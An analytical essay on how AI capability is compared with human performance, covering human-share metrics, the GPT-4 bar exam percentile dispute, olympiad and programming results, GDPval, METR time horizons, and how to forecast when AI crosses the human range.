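The levels set thresholds, but an evaluator still has to choose the tasks and find the skilled adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a procedure that divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, the AI and a large sample of people do the same private tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The result is the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms on that faculty.

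Burnell and colleagues want the sample to represent all adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Richard Ngo's 2023 forum post *Clarifying and predicting AGI* instead compares AI with experts. It defines a "t-AGI" as a system that outperforms most human experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time t for the task. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at sitting exams or giving legal opinions, and a one-month AGI at writing large software applications. Ngo chose experts because laypeople have so little experience with most tasks that "beating most humans" at coding, for example, isn't well defined.

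For hard specialist work, Ngo is right. Most adults can't program at all, so an AI that writes one simple program correctly beats them. For an ability that everyone uses, such as memory, a sample of ordinary adults makes more sense. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses another standard, "a well-educated adult", and reports an "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%. A score of 60% doesn't mean that the AI matches 60% of adults.

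Romero and colleagues would use the whole world as the reference group. They give each problem a level based on the fraction p of the world's population who would solve it:

$$L = -\log_B p$$

With B = 10, a problem that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and a problem that one in 100,000 can solve is at level 5. An AI's level then shows how rare its ability would be in a person. Nobody has given these problems to a random sample of humanity, so the researchers start from results on existing tests, such as the PISA school surveys, and ask a language model to estimate how the rest of the world would do. They checked this method by predicting a test's full results from those of a subgroup, and the best versions had low errors. However, extrapolating from some test-takers to all of them is a much smaller step than extrapolating from all test-takers to the whole world, which the check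 doesn't cover.

### Equal conditions

People and AI systems work so differently that it is difficult to give them equal conditions. Ngo's definition sets a time limit only for the humans, because he expects that an AI able to do a task at all can nearly always do it cheaply. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that needs six hours.

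Tools raise a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues propose testing an AI together with its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the tools from the model. They concede that this is a little like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

People taking a timed test also use what they learned beforehand. A commenter on Ngo's post gives the example of the physicist Edward Witten, who could answer many questions about string theory in one second thanks to years of earlier thought. If the test includes those questions, a one-second task requires far more than one second of human work. Ngo replied that it is unfair to choose questions one expert happens to have studied for years, and that the fair test would be to give both sides the whole research project. This reply works for a single expert's private knowledge, but it is less convincing for a profession, because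 years of accumulated knowledge are most of what makes its members qualified.

### Three counts from the same results

Once the results are in, an evaluator can summarise them in at least three ways:

- **Share matched on total score:** add up each person's scores over all the tasks, and count the people whose total the AI equals or beats.
- **Average share matched task by task:** find the share of people the AI equals or beats on each task separately, and average these shares.
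- **Share of tasks above the median:** count the tasks on which the AI beats the median specialist.

In symbols, let the AI score a_j on task j and let person i score x_ij, with n people and m tasks. Let the function 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$H_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_j a_j \ge \sum_j x_{ij}\Big]$$

$$H_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_i\sum_j \mathbf{1}[a_j \ge x_{ij}]$$

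$$H_{\text{median}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \mathbf{1}[a_j > \text{median}_i\, x_{ij}]$$

In this imaginary example, ten specialists each have one strong subject, and an AI is good at four of five tasks and bad at the other. Each task is worth ten points.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 28 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
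| C | 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 28 |
| E | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 28 |
| G | 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 29 |
| H | 5 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| I | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 31 |
| J | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 29 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
| AI | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 |
| People the AI matches | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 9 |

The AI matches 90% of the specialists on total score. It matches 80% of them on each of four tasks and none on the fifth, for an average of 64%. It beats the median specialist on 80% of the tasks.

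The three numbers also change by different amounts when the AI improves. If a new version of the AI scores 4 instead of 2 on task 5, the share on total score rises to 100% and the task-by-task average rises to 72%. The share of tasks above the median stays at 80%, because 4 is still below the median of 5.

An AI can match a high share of people on total score and still be unable to replace them as a group. An employer with all ten specialists would give each task to whoever is best at it and get 50 points, while the AI gets 30. Ngo accounts for this with "(t, n)-AGI", which has to beat any group of n people working together for time t.

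Combining results across faculties can also make a competent system look extraordinary. An AI just above the median on each of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties beats only about half the sample on each. But if the faculties were independent, just one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Real abilities tend to be correlated, so more people would manage it, but the profile would still be unusual. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and above it on none, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, because no single person is an expert at everything.

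*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* objects to any single scale because an AI may be as good as experts at one thing and useless at another. The objection is strongest against the total, which completely hides the failure on task 5 that is obvious in the results for each task.

Comparing average scores doesn't give any of the three counts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Romero and colleagues report that experts average about 70% and leading models 85–88%. An AI that scores 88% would match every expert if they all scored between 65% and 75%, but only half of them if half scored 95% and the rest 45%.

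### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI made the best-known claim about the share of people an AI matches in March 2023, when it released GPT-4 and said the model had placed in "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice in the United States. A separate paper reported that GPT-4 scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which Tech Brew (2024) notes is high enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam.

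Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, didn't dispute that GPT-4 would pass, but asked who the other test-takers were. The 90th percentile is roughly what a score of 297 earns in the February sitting in Illinois. Many people in that sitting have already failed in July, and they score well below test-takers in general. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* compares the model with other groups:

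| Reference group | Whole exam | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th percentile | – |
| Recent July test-takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Those who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last row, which Martínez describes as licensed or soon-to-be licensed lawyers, is closest to what people usually mean by "qualified". GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle of that group overall and near the bottom on essays. Removing everyone who failed lowers the percentile of a model that passed, because it removes only people who scored below the model. The drop from the 62nd percentile to the 48th is what we would expect if about 73% of first-time takers pass, since the 38% who beat GPT-4 would then be 52% of those who passed.

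The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Some of his figures rest on estimates, including the conversion from scores to percentiles. But whatever the exact numbers are, a claim of "90th percentile" means little without a stated comparison group, and the February group was a poor choice for a claim about test-takers in general.

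One remedy is to report several human groups side by side. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* does this on Epoch AI's capability scale, with reference points from crowd workers to PhD-level specialists and top performers.

Even a comparison with the right group of people wouldn't show whether GPT-4 could practise law. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the bar exam works as a test of people because the understanding they need to pass carries over to the job, while an AI's score shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers. This understates the score a little, since producing correct answers to legal questions is a real part of legal work. But a lawyer who passes can usually also advise a nervous client, and we can't assume that an AI with the same score can.

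### Programming ratings and the mathematics olympiad

Contests seem ideal for measuring a human share, because thousands of motivated people do the same tasks under the same rules. Programming contest sites such as Codeforces rate contestants much as chess federations rate players. A logistic curve converts the gap between two ratings into the higher-rated contestant's chance of winning. On the standard Elo scale, a 200-point gap means a 76% chance, and a 400-point gap means about 91%. The AI's human share is the fraction of rated contestants below it. The rating contains more information than the share, because two AIs rated above every human have the same share but can have different ratings.

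Both numbers describe how often the AI outscores others in contests. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that a model that beats another at Codeforces 99.9% of the time isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding. When a contest rewards speed, a system can also gain a high rating by solving the same problems as everyone else slightly faster. The reference group consists of people who enter contests, many of them students, so it may not include a professional who has maintained a banking system for twenty years.

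The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for pre-university students, with a maximum score of 42. In July 2026, 7 of its 666 contestants had perfect scores. Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* reports that two AI systems, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note 3.0, also scored 42, and describes the grading as official. If the companies' claims are right, each system scored at least as high as every contestant and higher than 98.9% of them. Any other system that scores 42 on this contest will get the same percentages, even if it is much more capable.

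Canary Institute proposes counting how rare a person would have to be to match the machine. It uses the American system of contests and a birth cohort of about 4.1 million:

| Achievement | Americans per year | Rarity | First AI, according to the post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qualifying for the AIME, a national contest | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
| Olympiad team member | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | AlphaProof (2024) |
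| Olympiad gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
| Perfect olympiad score | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | Celia and dots-note 3.0 (2026) |

The post then converts each rarity into an IQ, which comes to 177 for the perfect score. It counts everyone who didn't reach a level as unable to reach it, but most of the 4.1 million never trained for the olympiad, and some may have had the talent. The team has six members because the rules let each country send six students. A country with a tenth of the population can also send six, so making the team would look ten times as common there. Among olympiad contestants, 1 in 95 got a perfect score in 2026. The rarity of 1 in 8 million therefore depends more on how people get into the contest than on how hard the problems are.

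### GDPval and the work of professionals

Much professional work, unlike exams and contests, has no correct answer, so OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses professionals to judge the results. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 mostly digital occupations and include work on slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied the finished product. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

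For the main results, OpenAI used 220 of the tasks. Other professionals from the same occupation read each request and ranked the unlabeled human and AI versions of the work. Each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, so each task gave nine comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Elsewhere in the paper, OpenAI says that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit that figure. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Much stronger models have come out since these 2025 results.

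The 47.6% is a win rate against one expert per task, so it doesn't mean that Claude Opus 4.1 matched 47.6% of professionals. It can still estimate one of the three counts, the average share of professionals matched on each task. Over many tasks, the two would be equal if each task's expert were a random member of the profession. But OpenAI required experts to have at least four years' experience and a strong record of promotion and recognition, which should make the win rate lower than it would be against typical professionals. The experts also had the advantage of doing tasks they had written themselves.

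With only 220 tasks, the chance selection of tasks could move the result by up to about seven points either way. The graders are another source of error, since two human graders agreed on 71% of comparisons. If their disagreements were random mistakes, each grader would be right about 82% of the time, and an AI that was better on 95% of tasks would appear to win only 79%. Some of the disagreement is surely a real difference in taste, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but a win rate of 80% could still understate the AI's lead.

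The comparisons weren't perfectly blind either, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The score also depended on the model's setup. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when OpenAI told it to check its work and layout more carefully and made other changes.

GDPval gives the AI everything it needs to know in the request. In a real job, finding out what the client wants is often part of the work, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less context. GDPval's results are good evidence that AI could produce many kinds of professional documents at close to expert quality in 2025. They are weaker evidence about whole occupations, because the tasks leave out conversations with colleagues, proprietary software and physical work.

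### People who give up

A person who stops halfway through a test usually gets a low score, which raises the share of people the AI matches. Suppose ten specialists start a long task, six finish, and the AI beats three of those six. If the evaluator leaves out the four who gave up, the share is 50%. If the four count as beaten, it is 70%. If all four would have beaten the AI with better pay or more time, the true share is 30%.

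METR's human baseliners failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks, often for reasons METR considers irrelevant to the task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses those failures to define a different horizon, the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than the baseliners. For GPT-5 this was about 4.5 hours, twice its 50% horizon. The post argues that an imperfect human comparison is better than a fixed success rate that people may not reach.

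The result depends heavily on how hard the people tried. The fitted curve for the baseliners gives them a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks, and the post used that curve to project that AI would pass people at every task length in September 2026. Assuming that motivated people would succeed 80% of the time moved the date to April 2027. METR could resolve much of this uncertainty by paying people enough to finish, but that would be expensive, as the cost of a single 160-hour attempt shows.

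### Too few experts

The hardest tasks have the smallest reference groups, and a small sample can't show that an AI is better than nearly everyone. Suppose the AI's true share is q, so that it matches a randomly chosen specialist with probability q. It then matches all n specialists in a sample with probability

$$q^n$$

For ten specialists and a true share of 74%, this is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. An AI that matches all ten may therefore still be worse than a quarter of the profession. The table gives the lowest true share that is consistent with a perfect result, at the usual 95% confidence level:

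| Specialists tested, all matched by the AI | Lowest plausible human share |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 300 | 99% |

A sample of ten people can't locate the 99th percentile, because it has only about a 10% chance of including anyone from the top 1%. Some research fields may not have 300 specialists, let alone 300 who are willing to take a test. Burnell and colleagues also consider requiring the AI to match the best person in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also tends to rise as the sample grows, which makes the test harder for the AI to pass.

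These calculations assume a random sample. Romero and colleagues observe that AI researchers often recruit whoever is easy to find, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. A larger sample of that kind makes the estimate more precise but not more representative.

### Tasks chosen because people find them hard

Choosing tasks by how badly people did on them can also inflate the share. Suppose every specialist solves a random half of a large pool of problems. Three specialists try each problem, and the test's designers keep the one in eight that all three failed. Those three score 0% on the test, so an AI that solves a tenth of the problems beats them all, even though a fourth specialist would solve half. Real problems differ in difficulty, so the effect is usually smaller, but the human comparison should always come from people whose results played no part in choosing the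 tasks. If the designers instead drop every problem that current models solve, the models' share on the remaining problems will be too low.

Some tasks are hard for people because of limits that computers don't have. A pocket calculator matches 100% of mathematicians at multiplying ten-digit numbers in a fixed time, but that doesn't make it a better mathematician. Burnell and colleagues therefore want tests to include tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. In March 2026, eight months after an AI reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad, the best frontier model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that people can solve. A human share measured only on tasks that people find hard would not have shown this gap.

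## What a trend in the human share predicts

The shape of a trend in the human share depends on how fast AI improves and how many people are at each level of ability. An AI that improves at a steady pace passes few people a year near the bottom of the human range, many in the middle and few again near the top.

### The S-curve of the human share

Suppose specialists' ability follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an AI's ability starts at a₀ and rises by s a year. After t years, its human share is

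$$H(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{a_0 + st - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above the mean. If the AI starts three standard deviations below the average specialist and gains one a year, the formula gives this series:

| Year | AI's ability, in standard deviations from the mean | Human share | Gain over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
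| 0 | −3 | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | −2 | 2% | 2 points |
| 2 | −1 | 16% | 14 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 34 points |
| 4 | +1 | 84% | 34 points |
| 5 | +2 | 98% | 14 points |
| 6 | +3 | 99.9% | 2 points |

A straight line through years 0 and 1 reaches 50% in year 23, twenty years late. A line through years 1 and 2 reaches it a year and a half late. A line through years 2 and 3 rises too early, reaching 100% halfway through year 4, when the true share is about 93%. The AI doesn't match 99.9% of specialists until year 6, and on a normal curve it never matches all of them.

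The repair is to convert each share back into standard deviations before drawing the line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(H) = \frac{a_0 - \mu}{\sigma} + \frac{s}{\sigma}\,t$$

The right-hand side is a straight line in t. Shares of 0.1%, 2% and 16% become −3, −2 and −1, and a line through those points gives the correct share for every later year.

A similar conversion corrected a mistake about ImageNet, a test in which programs identify what is in a photograph. In *Performance Trends in AI*, srconstantin (2017) first claimed that progress in image recognition was slowing, then withdrew the claim because gains in accuracy have to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. On a logarithmic scale of errors, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly linear, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) lists the best error rates as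 28.2% in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points a year from 2010 to 2012 and by 3.6 points a year from 2012 to 2015, while the error rate fell by about 26% a year and then by about a third a year.

The conversion works for the human share only if the assumed distribution is roughly right. Suppose a fifth of a profession's members are, on average, five standard deviations better than the rest. An AI that starts two standard deviations below the average of the ordinary members and gains one a year would match 2%, 13% and 40% of the profession in years 0 to 2. Converted with a normal curve, those shares predict 90% before the end of year 3. But the share would stay around 80% in years 4 to 6, because almost nobody is between the two groups, and reach 90% only in year 7. Real professions may be lopsided in this way. The forum post *How broad is the human cognitive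 spectrum* argues that on many cognitive tasks the median practitioner is close to a beginner. If so, an AI could pass half of the practitioners quickly and need far longer to pass the rest.

A test designer can always make human ability fit a normal distribution by ranking everyone and giving each rank the matching number of standard deviations, as IQ tests do. But we then have to assume instead that the AI's ability rises steadily in those units. That assumption would be false in the lopsided profession, where the AI would appear to stall for two years while improving as fast as ever.

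The conversion also magnifies sampling error when the share is close to 0% or 100%. If an AI matches 1 specialist out of 100, the 95% interval for its true share runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. That range spans almost two standard deviations, or two years of progress in the example. If the AI matches 50 out of 100, the interval spans only half a standard deviation. Shares measured early, when the AI matches few specialists, are therefore a poor basis for a forecast even if the assumed distribution is correct.

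### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts, a research group, has collected dates for when programs reached the level of human beginners and of the best people:

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 1957 (beginner) | 2006 (above the best human rating) | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 (beginner) | 2017 (better than the best player) | over 30 |
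| Checkers | 1952 (respectable amateur) | 1994 (world class) | about 40 |
| StarCraft | beginner | high professional | about 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 (trained person) | 3 |

Winning a famous match doesn't prove that a program is the better player overall, so the match may be the wrong end point. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, was rated 2851. The starting point is less certain because it comes from a chart whose numbers AI Impacts couldn't trace to a source. The chart rates a 1957 program at about 800, a beginner's level.

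Go programs crossed the top of the human range very quickly. In September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. But *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first programs better than beginners to 1987 at the latest. The human share among all Go players had therefore been climbing for decades before the share among professionals went from about zero to nearly everyone within months.

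The three-year figure for ImageNet is based on very few people. AI Impacts' untrained humans were five people who recognised between 74% and 89% of images, and the trained human was the better of two annotators. For other tasks, there is no measurement of the lower end of human performance. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to continue this work but changed course, partly because developers had tested some programs only against experts.

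Recent crossings look much faster. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has repeatedly risen from well below an expert baseline to match or exceed it in one to two years. When GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, came out in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems went from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025.

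These intervals can't be compared directly with the 49 years for chess. A model that scores 39% on GPQA is already well above a beginner, so the one-year interval covers only the last part of the range. The list also includes only tests on which AI has caught up. Margondai and colleagues report that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, so that crossing is unfinished and its length is still unknown.

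An estimate that covers more of the range comes from *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which places groups of people on the same scale as AI models, using 30 mostly technical and scientific benchmarks:

| Group | Score | AI reaches this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average human (mostly crowd workers) | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
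| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

On this trend, the crossing takes just under five years. The projection has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but this leaves out the uncertainty about where top performers belong. Their position rests on two scores of 90%, one from a top player on the GeoBench benchmark and one from a three-time olympiad gold medallist on a set of hard maths problems. The choice of benchmarks matters even more. The analysis leaves out eight that are easy for people and hard for AI. With those included, the average human ranks above the domain experts, because researchers tested average people mostly on common-sense questions and experts mostly on hard science.

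### Is the human range narrow or wide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has long argued that the human range is narrow because all human brains have nearly the same design. By any objective measure, he argues, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is far bigger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains that, on this view, an AI that took a decade to get from mouse to chimpanzee might pass the average person one day and Einstein the next. The human share would then jump from almost nothing to 100%, and a forecaster would have no time to fit an S-curve.

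AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the range is wide, because people's performance varies enormously on the tasks we care about. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of contestants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study of laboratories found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

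The similarity of human brains doesn't show that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly, and AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects that inference outright. Breaking one part can make a machine much worse, but that doesn't mean the working machine was easy to build. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if it were very hard to design a better brain. AI Impacts points out that brain-dead people often have brain structures very similar to everyone else's, yet nobody would conclude that an AI at their level is nearly as capable as a living person.

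Mutations explain why people differ but not why the differences should be large compared with the gap between a mouse and a person. Slate Star Codex considers the possibility that chess is so unnatural for the brain that the worst players are nearly as bad as anyone could be, which would make the range in chess wide even if the range in general intelligence were narrow. But people drive with abilities they use all the time, and in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers. Perhaps the cars had better reflexes than any person but coped worse with ice, so that only their average performance was human-like. A share based on total scores could then stay in the middle of the range for years, even though the AI was never near human level at any single part of the task.

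The two views differ on how long AI should spend inside the human range compared with the time it takes to get there. In chess, the first complete program already played like a beginner, and programs took another 49 years to cross the rest of the human range. In Go, they took at most 19 years to reach beginner level and more than 30 more to reach the top. Both games fit the wide view. Image recognition fits the narrow view better, since it took about 14 years to match an untrained person and another 3 to match a trained one. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games, and Yudkowsky's claim is about general intelligence, so decades in chess are only weak evidence against it. The benchmark analysis is the closest thing to a test with general systems, and its figure of about five years is much shorter than the board games took but far longer than an overnight jump.

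### Above the best person

Once the human share reaches 100%, it doesn't reflect further progress, which in chess was large. Programs gained about 2,100 rating points between 1957 and 2006, or 43 a year. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, a further gain of 656 points, or 47 a year. Programs therefore improved about as fast above the human range as inside it, even though the human share stayed at 100% once they were above it.

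Ratings keep rising because programs can play one another. Converting the human share to standard deviations doesn't help, because a share of 100% corresponds to infinity. An analyst could extend the line to six or seven standard deviations, but on a normal curve only about one person among eight billion is more than 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, so values beyond that don't describe anyone.

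Ngo's (t, n)-AGI raises the upper limit of the metric by comparing an AI with a group instead of one person. Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would beat all of humanity working together for a year. The idea is clear but hardly measurable, since nobody can run the human side of the test.

### A human share as the definition of general AI

Forecasters also need a threshold for general AI, and they can set it as a human share. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The standard is how professionals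 performed in 2025, so it doesn't rise if people get better with AI's help.

In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). It asked how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year if they do. The median probability was 80% in both groups. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. These years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% probability of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%).

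Requiring the 90th percentile instead of the median probably delays these dates only a little. On a normal curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, a distance the imaginary AI in the first table covers in about 15 months. Requiring it in every occupation adds a much longer delay, because the slowest occupation sets the date. If AI passes the 90th percentile in 100 occupations at times that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three years, it passes in the last occupation about seven and a half years after the average one.

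The wording may also have affected the answers. A footnote in the institute's post describes the question as one about top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sets a higher standard for human performance but a looser requirement for the tasks.

The same experts expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, twenty years before their median date for AGI. Their median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. So the experts were probably too cautious about software in the short run. This is weaker evidence about their AGI date, which depends on the occupations where AI improves most slowly.

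### Experts with a time limit

A human share can depend on how much time people get. An AI that beats most experts who have ten minutes may lose to the same experts when they have a week. Ngo's definition of t-AGI specifies this time. A one-second AGI beats most experts at recognising objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical, a one-minute AGI at answering questions about a short text, and a one-day AGI at reviewing scientific papers or developing new apps. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can nearly always split longer projects into parts.

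Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with proposing the human time horizon as a way to describe AI capabilities. When he published the idea in 2023, he considered existing systems to be one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from one-hour AGIs. In a discussion under *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he guessed that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, and said he could be persuaded to double or halve that period. That growth rate means doubling every 165 days, the same doubling time METR later found on its original suite for models released since 2023. The match is partly luck, because Ngo's t requires beating most experts at most mental work, while METR's horizon requires succeeding half the time at software tasks.

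Daniel Kokotajlo replied that t would grow slowly at first and then faster. He expected skill at half-hour tasks to carry over to much longer ones, and he expected AI that could do such tasks to speed up AI research. Another commenter doubted that length is the right measure of difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor may each take a person a month, but the commenter expected that language models would soon be able to write the summary and would never be able to invent the sensor. Ngo agreed that AI won't master all one-month tasks at once, but expected the dates when it masters each one to be closer together than people would otherwise think.

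RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR also uses in its suite, was an early direct test of how the comparison between AI and humans depends on time. With two hours, the top agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the agents, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that AI matched the experts up to a limit of around four hours. These results are from 2024 and early 2025 and no longer describe the best agents, but they show that whether the same systems beat experts at machine-learning research could depend on the time allowed.

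### Where the two curves cross

In 2026, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposed the human-relative horizon, which combines this comparison with METR's method. It is the task length at which the AI's logistic curve crosses the human baseliners' curve.

Let A stand for the AI and H for the people, each with a 50% horizon h and a slope β, as in METR's formula. The logistic function gives equal probabilities only for equal inputs, so at the crossing length t*

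$$\beta_A(\log h_A - \log t^*) = \beta_H(\log h_H - \log t^*)$$

Collecting the terms with t* gives

$$\log t^* = \frac{\beta_A \log h_A - \beta_H \log h_H}{\beta_A - \beta_H}$$

which is the same as

$$t^* = h_A\left(\frac{h_A}{h_H}\right)^{\beta_H/(\beta_A-\beta_H)}$$

Take an invented AI with a horizon of 320 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, and people with a horizon of 90 minutes. If the people's slope is 0.4, the exponent is 0.4/0.2 = 2, and the crossing is at 320 × (320/90)² ≈ 4,045 minutes, or about 67 hours. Small changes in the people's slope have very large effects:

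| People's slope | Crossing length | Success rate of both at the crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 19 hours | 25% |
| 0.4 | 67 hours | 10% |
| 0.5 | 126 days | 0.4% |
| 0.55 | about 700 years | 0.0006% |
| 0.6 | never | – |

When the slopes are equal, the curves never cross, and the AI is more reliable at every length.

This is why the measure can produce a forecast of sudden success. A 50% horizon becomes infinite only if β falls to zero, meaning that longer tasks are no harder for the AI than short ones, but the human-relative horizon becomes infinite as soon as the AI's slope falls to match the people's, provided the AI already has the longer 50% horizon. Suppose the people's slope is 0.4 and the AI's falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in four equal steps, with both 50% horizons unchanged. The crossing moves from 67 hours to 157 hours, then to 36 days, then to more than 15 years, and finally disappears.

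The baseliners' fitted 50% horizon is 98 minutes. On METR's data up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the human-relative horizon had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon. An exponential with a 1.9-month doubling time reaches a horizon of one month in December 2026, four years before the 50% trend does. But a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date, fitted much better, and the post uses it to predict that AI will pass the baseliners at every task length in September 2026. The hyperbola is statistically preferred only when GPT-2 and GPT-3 are left out, and the post warns that this result is sensitive to such choices. Extending the trend in the slopes instead, for OpenAI's models alone, gives a date around 2029.

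Claude Opus 4.5 had a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released less than a week earlier, had one of 440 minutes. The post treats the huge figure as a sign that Claude had caught up with the baseliners, not as a measurement. The horizon is very sensitive to Claude's slope, which was 0.40, compared with 0.38 for the baseliners. With a slope of 0.41, the formula would give about 490 years, over 900 times less than with 0.40.

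Some of the jump also reflects unreliability on short tasks. For a given 50% horizon, a flatter success curve means more successes on long tasks but more failures on short ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had this weakness, with an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. An AI can therefore gain thousands of years of human-relative horizon by becoming less reliable on short tasks while its 50% horizon stays the same.

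The baseliners are also a weak standard because many gave up on long tasks to earn speed bonuses on others. Extended to one-month tasks, their curve predicts a success rate of 3%, which surely underestimates what a motivated engineer could do in a month. If people succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of the fitted 22%, Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would be 35.9 minutes, slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4. The same change delays the post's forecast crossing date by less than four months, to the end of December 2026. That later date comes from a hyperbola fitted to horizons that are just as sensitive to the slopes, so the small delay is less reassuring than the post suggests.

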